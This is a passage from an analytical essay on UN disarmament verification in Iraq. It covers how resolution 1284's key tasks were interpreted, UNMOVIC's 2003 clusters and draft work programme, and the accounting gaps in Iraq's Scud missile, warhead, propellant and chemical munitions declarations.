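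Burleigh read the same paragraphs differently. If Iraq fulfilled the key tasks and met the resolution's other requirements, the Council could decide whether to suspend sanctions. The key tasks were only part of what Iraq had to do before the Council would consider lifting sanctions.

| | Needed for suspension | Needed for lifting |
|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | Progress on the key tasks, as evidence of cooperation | Completion of the key tasks |
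| United States | Completion of the key tasks and the resolution's other requirements | Completion of every disarmament obligation, including those outside the list |

So under the French reading, completing the list would have ended the sanctions, while under the American one it would have suspended them for a renewable 120 days. Outside summaries also differed on the conditions for suspension. The United Nations announced that suspension would follow 120 days of cooperation with the monitoring system, while the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, wrote in a summary that December that Iraq would have to fulfil the key tasks.

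The French reading fits paragraph 34 better, because the chairman would have little reason to report on progress if only completion counted. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who became UNMOVIC's chairman in 2000, similarly recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix 2003) that he was to consider the progress made in resolving the key tasks. The American reading has some support in paragraph 33, which refers to "fulfilling the work programmes in all the aspects". Neither paragraph states how much progress would be enough. If the list had twelve tasks, Iraq could not tell whether it had to finish three or eleven. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* pointed out at the time that the Council had left both "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects" for later discussion.

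Clearer wording might not have changed Iraq's answer in 1999. Bahrain's ambassador told the UN Security Council that Iraq had announced its total rejection of the resolution before the vote. The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, saw no sign that Iraq would cooperate on any terms except an unconditional end to the sanctions, which no Council member was offering. But the text was still ambiguous when Iraq readmitted inspectors three years later.

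### From a million entries to 29 clusters

UNMOVIC spent much of the time before it could enter Iraq compiling and analysing what was already known. It first had to decide whether the Council meant the issues of December 1999 or those that existed when inspections resumed. It chose the latter, so its list would cover issues existing on and after 27 November 2002.

According to its working document of 6 March 2003, UNMOVIC started from UNSCOM's report of January 1999 and the Amorim report. It then examined the material behind them, including Iraq's full, final and complete disclosures. It added what had arrived since, including four years of overdue monitoring declarations, Iraq's declaration of December 2002, information from suppliers, inspection reports, overhead images and intelligence. The resulting database had about a million entries.

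UNMOVIC first used these to write an internal paper on about 100 unresolved issues, with references to the database, including confidential entries. It then grouped the issues into 29 clusters: 5 on missiles, 6 on munitions and other means of delivery, 7 on the chemical programme and 11 on the biological programme. The IAEA kept the nuclear account. On 7 March, eleven days before the inspectors left Iraq, Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC had declassified the 173-page document and would give it to any member that asked.

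Each cluster has four parts. The first two give the background, including Iraq's statements and UNSCOM's earlier findings. The third gives UNMOVIC's assessment and the questions it considered open. Most were open because Iraq had not supplied convincing evidence, and a few because the evidence conflicted with Iraq's account. These situations call for different responses, because missing evidence leaves the account unproven, while conflicting evidence means that something in the account or the evidence is wrong.

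The fourth part, UNMOVIC's main addition to the work of 1999, suggests what Iraq could do to resolve the issue. UNMOVIC believed that the Council had demanded precise tasks to protect Iraq against any "moving of the goalposts", that is, against inspectors asking for more evidence after Iraq had supplied what they first requested. If the inspectors wrote down their requests in advance, Iraq and the Council could compare any later demand with the original text.

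### Why the solutions were harder to define than the issues

UNMOVIC acknowledged that this safeguard had limits. It wrote that describing an issue precisely is generally "not too difficult", but that exhaustively defining the ways to solve it is "often hard".

Suppose 50 shells are missing. Inspectors can record that in one line, but to list every acceptable solution, they would have to know whether a depot ledger survives, whether the soldiers who moved the shells will talk, and what is left in the pit where the shells supposedly burned. If the inspectors insist on the ledger and someone destroyed it in 1991, the country can never complete the task. If they accept any convincing evidence, the country can try other routes, but it depends on the inspectors' judgment of what is convincing.

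UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) listed three kinds of supporting evidence: documents, testimony from participants, and physical evidence. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so nobody could tell from it whether two witnesses and a partly preserved pit would make up for a lost ledger.

The fourth part of each cluster also only suggested what Iraq "could do", whereas paragraph 7 called for a definition of what the Council required. UNSCOM had at least called its priority issues necessary conditions. The actions UNMOVIC suggested were neither necessary nor sufficient, because Iraq might resolve an issue in some other way, or carry out the action and leave UNMOVIC unconvinced. Blix added that UNMOVIC might still adjust the document in light of new information, which was sensible but meant that what Iraq was asked to do could still change.

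On 12 February 2003 Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who, it said, had taken part in the unilateral destruction of chemical items in 1991. Blix called the list useful. On 7 March he told the Council that if Iraq still had such detailed information about the participants, it must surely also have records of the quantities destroyed. The inference was fair and implied no bad faith, but from Iraq's side, answering one request had led to another.

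UNMOVIC wrote that reinforced monitoring might provide "compensation and confidence" where Iraq could not satisfactorily resolve an issue. This was the Amorim panel's idea, and it had the same weakness against hidden stocks.

### Whether Iraq could pass the test

UNMOVIC's documents, and press summaries of the work programme that followed, use a few verbs to describe the actions required of Iraq. Inspectors can check some of these actions fairly easily, but judging others depends on whether they believe what they receive.

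| Verb | Example | How inspectors would know that Iraq had done it | Could Iraq pass if it had hidden nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide | Give the name and address of a part's foreign supplier | They contact the supplier and compare records | Yes, if it knows the supplier |
| Facilitate | Help to arrange private interviews | The interviews take place | Yes, if the people asked agree |
| Present | Hand over any remaining VX | They receive it, but cannot see whether it is all there was | It would have nothing to present |
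| Explain | Account for the warheads of Scud-type missiles | They find the explanation consistent with other evidence | It could explain, but might not be believed |
| Provide credible evidence | Show that it destroyed its mustard agent | They judge the evidence good enough | Only if such evidence survives |

For the weapons themselves, UNMOVIC usually asked Iraq to present whatever remained or provide evidence of its destruction. Blix had told the Council on 14 February that if the unaccounted-for items existed, Iraq should present them for destruction, and if they did not, it should present credible evidence of that.

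Whether Iraq handed over weapons or maintained that it had none, it would have had to provide credible evidence that none remained, and UNMOVIC had not defined "credible". If Iraq had handed over ten tonnes of mustard agent, for example, the inspectors would have destroyed it but would still have needed evidence that there was no more.

The rule was also harder on a country that had disarmed than on one that had not. A country with a hidden stock could always make some visible progress by giving part of it up, while a country with no stock depended on records and remains from 1991. Blix held that finding such evidence was Iraq's job, though he accepted that it might not be easy to provide in every case. Even good evidence of destruction would not always settle an account. When Iraq proposed to measure how much anthrax it had poured into the ground at one site, Blix replied that inspectors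 would then have to establish how much it had produced.

The tasks therefore gave Iraq useful directions, and it could meet many of the smaller requests, but it could not tell from them whether it had done enough. UNMOVIC could have declared an issue resolved only by using its own judgement, and the Council's members would then have decided whether they agreed.

A numerical limit made the dispute over a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, easier to settle. The limit was 150 kilometres, and the missile had flown 183 in a test. An international panel of experts met on 10 and 11 February 2003 and concluded that every version could exceed the limit. UNMOVIC ordered the missiles destroyed on 21 February, and Iraq began on 1 March. Iraq had argued that the missile complied, but it disputed the missile's range, not the meaning of the rule. The case was also easier than one about a stock that might not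 exist, because the inspectors could examine the missile.

### The years without inspectors

UNMOVIC covered December 1998 to November 2002 in a short separate part of its document, outside the 29 clusters. Iraq had declared weapons, materials and production for the earlier years, and inspectors could compare the figures. For the later period it declared that it had carried out no banned activities and had no banned items. Inspectors learn nothing from a material balance in which every entry is zero, because it closes automatically.

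UNMOVIC compared its position with that of inspectors in 1991, when Iraq denied having biological and nuclear weapons programmes. With no declared stocks or factories to start from, the 1991 inspectors had to rely on intelligence, suppliers, interviews and searches for documents. UNMOVIC now faced the same problem for chemical weapons and missiles too. The four years without inspections were long enough to be a concern, because Iraq had once built most of its main chemical weapons plant and begun large-scale production within about three years. It had also built a biological plant and produced more than 27,000 litres of agent there in two years.

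Several governments told UNMOVIC that Iraq had biological factories mounted on trucks, usually three to a set. Others reported underground plants in places from the northern mountains to a Baghdad hospital. UNMOVIC could not question the original sources about the trucks, and its inspections had found neither mobile nor underground production. It did not conclude that the reports were false, since Iraq could have dismantled such plants before the inspectors came.

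UNMOVIC suggested actions for this period that were more concrete than "provide credible evidence", because it could compare Iraq's answers with its own information. It wanted the names and employment records of everyone associated with the banned programmes. Iraq had listed fewer than 132 specialists for its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's database listed more than 325 people in research or responsible production posts at one establishment. UNMOVIC also wanted full details of foreign suppliers. Iraq had identified the supplier inadequately in almost 500 cases in the missile field, about 70 in the chemical field and about 40 in the biological field, often naming only the "local market".

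Iraq could have worked through gaps like these one by one, and both sides could have counted how many were left. But however many supplier addresses Iraq provided, they could not show that it had no secret factory. UNMOVIC acknowledged that the information might not bring full certainty, but hoped that, together with inspections and monitoring, it would raise confidence that no significant gaps remained.

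### The draft work programme

The 60 days in paragraph 7 began later than the inspections did. An advance team arrived on 27 November 2002, but Blix took 27 January 2003 as the formal start, according to Dawn's *UNSC ponders over new Blix report* (2003). That moved the deadline from late January to late March. Blix defended the interval by saying the inspectors had learned a great deal in Iraq that helped them select the tasks. As a result, for most of the inspections Iraq had no approved or even proposed list of key tasks and had to work from the documents of 1999.

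Several governments wanted the programme sooner. In a memorandum reproduced by ReliefWeb, France, Germany and Russia asked UNMOVIC to speed it up. South Africa suggested in a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2003) that a draft would help members who wanted a transparent and objective measure of Iraq's cooperation. UNMOVIC distributed the draft on Monday 17 March. It ran to 83 pages, including a 12-page annex on what Iraq had to do to complete each task.

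The table combines the summary in MEED's *Blix lists disarmament tasks as US moves towards war* (2003) with the subjects listed in the NZ Herald's *Blix lists 12 disarmament tasks left for Iraq*.

| | Subject | What Iraq had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scud missiles and their biological and chemical warheads | Turn them over or explain what happened to them |
| 2 | Technology from the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile whose engines powered the Al Samoud 2 | Provide information on it and related projects, and present any remaining Fahad missiles |
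| 3 | Research and development on missiles with ranges above 150 km | Hand over all related materials |
| 4 | Munitions for chemical and biological agents | Hand over any that remained and provide evidence about the programmes |
| 5 | Spray devices and drones | Provide information on drones and hand over spray tanks and similar devices |
| 6 | VX and its precursors | Present any remaining agent or evidence of its destruction |
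| 7 | Mustard agent and its precursors | The same |
| 8 | Sarin, cyclosarin and their precursors | The same |
| 9 | Anthrax | The same, with details of any work on drying it |
| 10 | Botulinum toxin | Present any remaining stocks, production records since 1989 and evidence of how many warheads Iraq had filled |
| 11 | Undeclared biological agents, including smallpox | Present any stocks and information on the work |
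| 12 | Banned activity since 1998 | Present any agents, precursors, missiles, and mobile or underground facilities |

UNMOVIC selected the tasks mainly by "the level of danger or threat" that an item would pose if it existed, according to the draft quoted in Dawn. Some tasks combined several clusters from the document of 6 March. The first task, for example, covered both Scud-type missiles and their special warheads, which had been separate clusters. The twelfth task came from the document's separate part on the years without inspectors.

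Danger is a sound reason to investigate something first, but a less obvious basis for a list that also measures progress, because it ignores how likely an item is to exist and how easily the question could be settled. Smallpox would be extremely dangerous, but there was no declared quantity to account for, and Iraq could have cooperated for months with little to show for it. None of the tasks in MEED's summary specifies how large a gap in the accounting UNMOVIC would accept.

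The draft had no completion date either. Blix had told the Council on 7 March that the key tasks would take neither years nor weeks "but months", provided Iraq was proactive and outside pressure continued. The programme assumed that Iraq would cooperate immediately, unconditionally and actively, as resolution 1441 of November 2002 required.

Blix introduced the draft work programme on 19 March, a day after the inspectors had left Iraq. He said the programme seemed to have "only limited practical relevance" in the circumstances. The IAEA (2003) published its own work programme for the nuclear account the same day. The US ambassador, John Negroponte, told the meeting that considering the drafts was incompatible with Iraq's conduct and with the reality on the ground.

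The Council took no decision, so none of the twelve tasks gained the status created by paragraph 7. The 120 days of cooperation had not begun either. At the end of February, UNMOVIC's monitoring cameras were still in Cyprus awaiting shipment to Baghdad.

On 22 April Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC would have to adapt the programme. It was meant to test the Iraqi government's declarations, but that government had disappeared, and coalition units were now searching for the weapons. He proposed that UNMOVIC verify and corroborate what these units found, using some of the methods in the draft.

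## The missile account: 817 of 819 missiles, but not their fuel and warheads

The draft work programme of March 2003 put Scud missiles and their warheads first, although UNSCOM had accepted the missile count more than five years earlier. Iraq had imported 819 Scud-B missiles, a Soviet type with a range of up to 300 kilometres, and UNSCOM was satisfied that it had accounted for 817. But inspectors could not establish what had happened to about 50 conventional warheads, over 500 tonnes of propellant, or the engines Iraq had tried to build itself. They suspected that if Iraq had kept any of these, it had also kept missiles to use them with.

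### How the main count closed

Iraq received the missiles between 1974 and 1988. From 1987 it converted more than half of them into the Al Hussein, a version with a range of about 650 kilometres. UNSCOM could check the starting total against the supplier's data. The table gives the balance from the United Nations text of January 1999.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
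| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the Iran-Iraq War, 1980 to 1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents; outside sources confirmed some firings |
| Used in tests and experiments, 1985 to 1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; outside sources confirmed some tests |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; outside sources confirmed nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
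| Destroyed by Iraq alone, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents, and engine remnants from 83 missiles |
| Total | 819 | |

The two missing missiles come from the last group, where UNSCOM found the remains of 83 engines out of 85. Physical evidence of destruction covered only 131 missiles, or 16 per cent of the total. For the other 686, UNSCOM relied on Iraqi documents and whatever outside confirmation it could get. This was hard to avoid, since a missile fired at Tehran in 1988 left no remains in Iraq. But a false firing record could have hidden a missile, and the account would still have balanced.

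UNSCOM's members accepted the count on 21 November 1997, at an emergency session requested by the Security Council. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) records that they were satisfied that all but two of Iraq's imported missiles "have been effectively accounted for". The letter's next paragraph lists missiles that Iraq had made itself, conventional and special warheads, and major missile parts as remaining priorities. It does not mention propellant, which UNSCOM had added to its list by June 1998. Iraq's complaint that the missile inquiry kept moving to new items was accurate on this point.

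### Warheads, fuel and melted engines

Iraq had imported 819 conventional warheads with the missiles and said it had made another 121. By June 1998 UNSCOM had surveyed and excavated every site where Iraq said there might be remnants. According to the Amorim panel's report to the UN Security Council, this work accounted for 83 of the 107 imported warheads that Iraq still had in April 1991 and some 80 of the 103 Iraqi-made ones. That left 24 imported and about 23 Iraqi-made warheads unaccounted for, which UNSCOM rounded to some 25 of each.

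UNSCOM presumed that it had collected all the remnants, so more digging at the same sites seemed unlikely to help. On 3 March 2003, Iraq still offered more digging, along with a recount and the names of eight people who it said had moved and destroyed the warheads. UNMOVIC could not yet tell whether any of this would resolve the matter.

The propellant consists of two liquids, a main fuel and an oxidizer that lets the fuel burn. In Iraq, only banned missiles used these liquids, so UNSCOM wanted a full account of both.

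| | Main fuel (tonnes) | Oxidizer (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared imports | 818 | 2,895 |
| Used in launches and engine tests | 661 | 2,436 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 20 | 52 |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone, according to Iraq | 137 | 407 |

Iraq supplied no documents for the imports or for the last row, which adds up to 544 tonnes. UNSCOM knew of two inventory diaries covering the period of the destruction, but Iraq maintained that it did not have them. Iraq also said it had disposed of about 410 tonnes of imported chemicals for mixing more of the main fuel, again without supervision.

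Iraq had imported about 1 tonne of fuel and 3.5 tonnes of oxidizer per missile, so the 133 missiles destroyed in 1991 would have needed about 133 tonnes of fuel and 470 of oxidizer. Iraq reported destroying similar amounts, 157 tonnes of fuel and 459 of oxidizer, some under supervision and some not. But the match cannot show that Iraq destroyed the propellant, because UNSCOM had estimated consumption from what each launch or test technically required. The amount left over was therefore bound to be fairly close to what the unfired missiles needed.

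The engine parts were even harder to account for. In 1988 Iraq set up Project 1728 to copy the Scud engine, but for years it told inspectors that the project was mainly meant to develop welding and other techniques for making agricultural pumps. It later declared that it had made about 80 combustion chambers with nozzles and had imported 35 turbo-pumps, which force propellant into the chamber. It said it had melted nearly all of them.

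When inspectors first dug for engine parts, they found far fewer than Iraq's inventories listed. Iraq then said it had dug up most of the missing parts in 1992 and taken them to foundries. Inspectors examined the resulting ingots and found traces of only three turbo-pumps and none of the expected evidence of combustion chambers. Iraq then said it had thrown the rest of the parts into rivers.

UNSCOM gave up counting parts and tried to balance their total weight, which it estimated at 108 tonnes. Iraq said it had melted 77 tonnes of this and presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, 12 tonnes more than it had claimed. Only 24 of the ingots showed any sign of engine parts, and the same foundries had been melting other scrap at the time. The Amorim panel listed the "rough correlation" of weights among UNSCOM's achievements, but that gave it too much credit. Weight doesn't distinguish turbo-pumps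 from scrap steel, so Iraq could have kept every pump and still produced the right total.

The last gap was small but potentially the most serious, because it might have involved complete missiles. In late 1995, Iraq handed over an inventory of what it had destroyed, which listed seven Iraqi-made missiles in the army's possession alongside the 85 imported ones. Iraq said the seven were "training" missiles or engines. UNSCOM found no remnants of them where Iraq said it had destroyed them.

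International experts whom UNSCOM consulted in July 1998 thought Iraq could have assembled a limited number of engines by the end of 1990, although it still had production problems. They also concluded that it could neither make nor assemble the gyroscopes that guide a missile, so any operational Iraqi-made missile would have needed imported ones. In February 2003 Iraq offered UNMOVIC metal fragments from its home-made engines. It had refused to give these fragments to UNSCOM because it objected to analysis in foreign laboratories.

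### From missing fuel to hidden missiles

UNSCOM reasoned that since the propellant had no other use, keeping any of it would indicate that Iraq had not destroyed all its missiles. It applied similar reasoning to the warheads. UNMOVIC repeated the argument in 2003, writing that the missing records and remnants suggested Iraq might have kept propellant and warheads "for a proscribed missile force".

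This argument infers hidden fuel from missing records, then hidden missiles from hidden fuel. The second inference is stronger, because a government that hides tonnes of corrosive liquid probably has missiles to use it in, although it might be saving the fuel for missiles it hopes to build later. The first is weaker because records can also be missing when the fuel has been destroyed. Suppose inspectors see a 10 per cent chance that a country kept its fuel. If it did, it will certainly have no genuine records of destroying it. If it destroyed the fuel in secret, there may still be an 80 per cent chance that no records survive. Learning that there are no records then raises the 10 per cent to only about 12.

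The missing fuel records were stronger evidence in Iraq's case, because Iraq had produced inventories of the missiles and engine parts it destroyed in 1991. If the chance of finding no fuel records after an honest destruction was 40 per cent, the probability that the fuel still existed would rise to about 22 per cent. That would justify further questions, but it is far too low to conclude that the fuel existed.

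Iraq replied in June 1998 that the question no longer mattered because the fuel had a storage life of seven years and the oxidizer ten, so any that remained would be useless. UNMOVIC investigated and concluded that both would still be usable, and that inspectors therefore had to verify their destruction. It did not explain in its published assessment how it reached this conclusion. Iraq had tried to restore old oxidizer in 1990, using over 150 tonnes of residue from its tanks, but said most of the product failed its tests.

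Even if Iraq had been right about the shelf life, its reply would have shown only that the fuel was a smaller military threat by 1998. The fuel also mattered as evidence of what Iraq had decided to keep in 1991. A government that hid usable fuel that year probably hid missiles too, even if the fuel later expired.

The gaps also differ greatly in size when measured in missiles. The next table is based on the ratio of propellant to missiles in Iraq's imports and on the assumption, for the sake of argument, that everything missing still existed.

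| Missing item | Quantity | Missiles it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Imported missiles | 2 | 2 |
| Iraqi-made missiles or "training" engines | 7 | At most 7 |
| Conventional warheads | About 50 | About 50 |
| Oxidizer | 407 tonnes | About 115 |
| Main fuel | 137 tonnes | About 137 |

A missile force needs every part, so the scarcest part limits its size, and on these figures Iraq could have had at most nine missiles. Iraq would also have needed launchers, and UNSCOM had accounted for all 14 operational mobile launchers. UNMOVIC still worried about a missing 50-tonne trailer of the type Iraq used to build launchers. Iraq said thieves had taken the trailer. Iraq also said it had refused a middleman's offer of five dismantled launchers in 1995, but UNMOVIC had no other evidence of the refusal.

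Some governments thought Iraq had many more than nine. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, published in October 2002, argued that gaps in Iraq's accounting suggested a covert force of "up to a few dozen" Scud-type missiles. The British government estimated about 20, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Praise tempered by concern* (2003). Neither figure can be reached by counting the missiles that UNSCOM had listed as missing. The accounts could support them only if some of the 817 entries were false.

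### Fourteen missiles reopened

On 27 January 2003, UNMOVIC told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003) that significant questions remained about whether Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles after the Gulf War. Iraq had declared that it used 14 Scud-B missiles as targets in a missile defence project in the 1980s. These were presumably among the 69 that UNSCOM recorded as used in tests and experiments. UNMOVIC said Iraq had produced no technical information about the project or data on the missiles it consumed.

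Iraq sent more information on 8 February, but UNMOVIC left the question open in its document of 6 March. UNMOVIC acknowledged that some Iraqi records supported the account, but it doubted that Iraq would have used valuable operational missiles on such a project. Outside data confirmed only a very small number of the launches Iraq had declared for that time. UNMOVIC asked for videotapes and tracking data, and wrote that it could not rule out that Iraq had kept some of the missiles.

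Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, called Blix's doubt absurd. He told the Mail & Guardian that only two imported missiles had been unaccounted for, along with seven or eight Iraqi-made ones that might never have worked. His 1994 advice to Israel that Iraq had no Scuds is weaker evidence, because it came a year before Iraq admitted how much it had concealed.

Fourteen missiles are less than 2 per cent of the 819 imported, but reopening their entries raised the number that might remain from 2 to 16, or to 23 counting the seven Iraqi-made missiles.

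UNMOVIC cited no new evidence against Iraq's account of the 14 missiles. It judged the existing evidence more strictly, in the same document that promised to protect Iraq against changing requirements. UNMOVIC did have an argument for looking again. UNSCOM's members had accepted the count as a whole, though nobody had independently confirmed every entry, and UNSCOM had already had to withdraw its favourable conclusions of June 1995. But the lack of outside confirmation was no worse in 2003 than in 1997, and in the 1995 case Iraq had handed over documents that contradicted its earlier declarations.

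Inspectors could have agreed to reopen a closed entry if new evidence contradicted it, but not merely because they had come to find the old evidence thin. That rule would have allowed the reversal of 1995 and kept the 14 entries closed. Its drawback is that an entry accepted too easily would stay accepted, so inspectors would have to examine each one more carefully before closing it. Nobody had written such a rule for Iraq, and the phrase "effectively accounted for" did not make clear whether the acceptance was final.

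Iraq itself may not have been able to account for every missile. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion, recovered an internal Iraqi account of the missiles that Iraq had reportedly never shown the UN. It had two versions, headed "Declaration" and "Facts". The "Facts" version listed 816 missiles and tried to explain the other three. It adequately explained one, whose engine Iraq had used as a replacement in a test flight in December 1990. The group judged the explanations for the other two incomplete. One depended on a nozzle with an illegible serial number that Iraqi officials had seen in the debris in 1992 but could not find again in 1996.

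So Iraq's private account was also two missiles short, and Iraq could not have met a demand to account for all 819 even if it was honest. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2006), the CIA later concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining Scuds in 1991, although it never found definitive evidence.

### Special warheads and the missing rings

The account of the special warheads for Scud-type missiles seemed nearly as complete as that of the missiles. Iraq declared 75 of these warheads, 50 chemical and 25 biological. It had declared 30 in 1991, and UNSCOM dealt with all of those. Iraq said it had destroyed the other 45 itself, and UNSCOM identified between 43 and 45 of them from remnants, which brought the total accounted for to between 73 and 75.

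The supplier had confirmed the total number of missiles, but the figure of 75 warheads came only from Iraq, and Iraqi officials had contradicted it. In August 1995, just after Hussein Kamal's defection, the head of Iraq's main missile facility said that Iraq had filled an order for 75 containers and then another for 25. The containers were apparently the canisters that held the agent inside a warhead. The following month, Lieutenant-General Amer al-Saadi gave the total as 75 warheads, and in 1997 he said that someone had wrongly told UNSCOM of 75 chemical warheads plus 25 biological ones.

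That could be an honest mistake. A person who hears "75, of which 25 were biological" can easily remember it as 75 plus 25, and an order for containers might include spares. But if the total was 100, 25 to 27 warheads were missing. Iraq had also damaged its credibility by planting extra nose cones at a destruction site, as it later admitted, to convince UNSCOM that all the declared warheads were there.

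Other evidence suggested that Iraq had kept some warheads longer than it said. The remains of 15 biological warheads did not fit Iraq's claim to have destroyed them all at once in July 1991. Inspectors had also found no remnants of biological warheads until Iraq admitted the programme in 1995. A laboratory dispute over traces of VX on some fragments cast doubt on what the warheads had contained. Inspectors again reasoned from a part to the whole, since keeping warheads would suggest that Iraq had also kept missiles.

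UNMOVIC also noted that UNSCOM had found Iraqi-made warheads filled with chemical or biological agent but none filled with high explosive. It thought this suggested that Iraq had intended all its Iraqi-made warheads for chemical or biological use, which would make the 25 or so that were missing much more alarming. That probably went too far, because the Iraq Survey Group reports that Iraq fired six Iraqi-made warheads in the Gulf War and presumes that they contained concrete.

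UNSCOM checked the number of Iraqi-made warheads by counting their imported structural rings, much as it used tail sections to check the number of R-400 bombs. It started from 196 to 200 and could account for 170 to 180, leaving a gap of 16 to 30.

UNMOVIC concluded that by 2003 an accurate and verifiable count of the rings was "no longer possible". Some rings had been ready to use, and others needed final machining. The unfinished rings fitted either a warhead or the body of a missile, so inspectors could account for those in warheads only by tracing every unfinished ring. Iraq had several thousand of these in 1998 and used about half of them in Al Samoud 2 missiles while no inspectors were in the country.

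Iraq proposed to count only the ready-to-use rings, saying it had never made warheads from the others. UNMOVIC was willing to accept this if original production records supported it. But UNMOVIC doubted Iraq's statement that it could not do the machining, because al-Saadi had said in July 2002 that making such rings was easy. UNSCOM had turned to the rings because Iraq would not provide its warhead production records, and by March 2003 UNMOVIC was asking for those records again.

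## The chemical account: 550 shells and a document about 6,526 bombs

The supplier had confirmed the starting total for missiles, but for chemical weapons UNSCOM had to start from Iraq's own figure. Iraq declared that in January 1991 it held 127,941 filled and empty special munitions, meaning bombs, shells, rockets and missile warheads that it had made or bought for chemical or biological use. UNSCOM could plausibly account for most of them, but it could not find 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, an agent that blisters the skin and can kill when inhaled. It also saw an Iraqi Air Force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped thousands fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared, which cast doubt on the starting total itself.

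### Sorting the munitions by evidence

UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*, an annex to its report of January 1999, groups the munitions by what Iraq said had happened to them. The table sorts them further by the evidence UNSCOM had.

| Iraq's account | Declared | Destroyed under supervision | Accounted for in other ways | Accepted without a count | Not accounted for |
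|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remained after the war | 56,281 | 40,048 | 16,263 | | |
| Destroyed in the war | 41,998 | | | About 34,000 | About 2,000 empty; 550 with mustard |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone | 29,662 | | | About 13,660 | About 15,900 empty; about 100 said to hold biological agents |
| Total | 127,941 | 40,048 | 16,263 | About 47,660 | About 18,550 |

UNSCOM had "a high degree of confidence" in its accounting for items Iraq had physically presented, "a certain degree" for those destroyed in the war, and "a lesser degree" for those Iraq had destroyed on its own.

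Inspectors watched the destruction of only 31 per cent of the munitions, and even those counts were approximate. They found 7,305 empty rockets where Iraq had declared 6,880, and 12,792 mustard shells where it had declared 13,000. UNSCOM attributed such differences to the difficulty of counting large piles of weapons.

UNSCOM's highest grade also covered nearly 14,000 shells that inspectors had never seen. They were among 15,616 empty shells that Iraq said it had converted into ordinary high-explosive shells. UNSCOM accepted the whole group because Iraq supplied documents on the conversion and inspectors found 1,779 of the shells. UNSCOM gave Iraq no credit for some 15,000 empty rockets and 600 empty bombs that Iraq said it had melted down, because it judged the ingots Iraq presented inadequate for proper verification, as it had with the melted missile engines.

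The munitions that UNSCOM accepted without a count fell between these extremes. Most were empty rockets in storage buildings that bombing had completely destroyed. Inspectors saw many wrecked rockets there, and in 1995 Iraq provided a document showing that it had stored 36,500 at the site. The wreckage supported the claim that the rockets were destroyed, and the document supported the number, which is reasonable evidence for items that carried no agent.

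Such documents were scarcer for the weapons Iraq had destroyed on its own. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (1998) quotes an Iraqi letter of November 1997 saying that Iraq had carried out this destruction "entirely unrecorded". But Iraq did produce supporting documents on the destruction of several hundred bombs and 45 missile warheads.

The published figures do not add up. For munitions destroyed in the war, 34,000, 2,000 and 550 total 36,550, or 5,448 fewer than the declared 41,998. UNSCOM probably left most of the filled munitions out of this summary. Besides the 550 shells, that group had 4,948 filled munitions, nearly all of them rockets containing the nerve agent sarin, and UNSCOM reported elsewhere in the annex that it had recovered the remains of about 4,000 rockets. Of the other two groups, one has parts that exceed its total by 30 and the other has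 parts that fall 2 short. Overall, about 5,420 munitions have no grade, nearly ten times the number of missing mustard shells.

The total also depends on what UNSCOM chose to count. It left out 20,000 mortar bombs filled with the riot-control agent CS, but included 241 aerial bombs filled with the same agent.

Iraq's own inventory was unreliable too. In January 2003 inspectors found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads at a depot 170 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Iraq then handed over four more from another depot, where inspectors later found another two. Iraq said it had overlooked the first 12 since 1991, when it stored about 2,000 at that depot. Blix told the Security Council that this could be true, but that the rockets could also be "the tip of a submerged iceberg". Iraq had made or bought more than 100,000 of these warheads, so it might have mislaid 18 by accident, but even then it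 could not vouch for its own figures.

### Why 550 shells outranked 15,900 empty casings

UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) states that the commission chose its priorities in the chemical account because resolving them would establish what had happened to Iraq's most advanced weapons and raise confidence in other parts of the account that still had gaps.

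The mustard shells met both tests better than the empty casings did. An army can fire a filled shell as it is, but an empty one first needs agent and a filling station. The 15,900 missing casings also made little difference to what Iraq could do, because it would have had plenty of substitutes even if it had proved that it melted them. According to UNMOVIC, in 1998 Iraq still had large stocks of ordinary shells and rockets similar to those it had modified for chemical use, and its industry could modify more.

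Tests contradicted Iraq's argument that the mustard in the 550 shells would have decayed. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) reported that mustard sampled in April 1998 from a dozen recovered shells was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years. UNSCOM concluded that the missing shells would be ready for combat use. UNMOVIC later found high-purity mustard in shells stored for more than twelve years.

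Iraq's sarin was much less durable. Iraqi documents showed that its average purity was below 60 per cent and fell below Iraq's own minimum of 40 per cent some 3 to 12 months after production. UNMOVIC could not fully account for about 4,800 rockets and 12 bombs filled with sarin-type agents, which would have held about 40 tonnes of agent, but it thought the agent was unlikely to still be usable.

The 550 missing shells contained far less. UNMOVIC (2004) put the filling at about 3.5 litres of mustard per shell, or about 1,925 litres in total. Mustard is roughly a quarter denser than water, so this would weigh about 2.4 tonnes. Inspectors worried more about this amount of mustard than about 40 tonnes of sarin because mustard has a longer shelf life.

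This was a sensible way to rank the items, but it required evidence about the particular agent and its container. Mustard kept well in shells, so a general claim that chemical weapons decay would have been wrong about them. It kept less well in aerial bombs. Iraqi documents referred to many bombs that leaked because the mustard had degraded and raised the pressure inside, so it could also have been wrong to assume that mustard lasts in any container.

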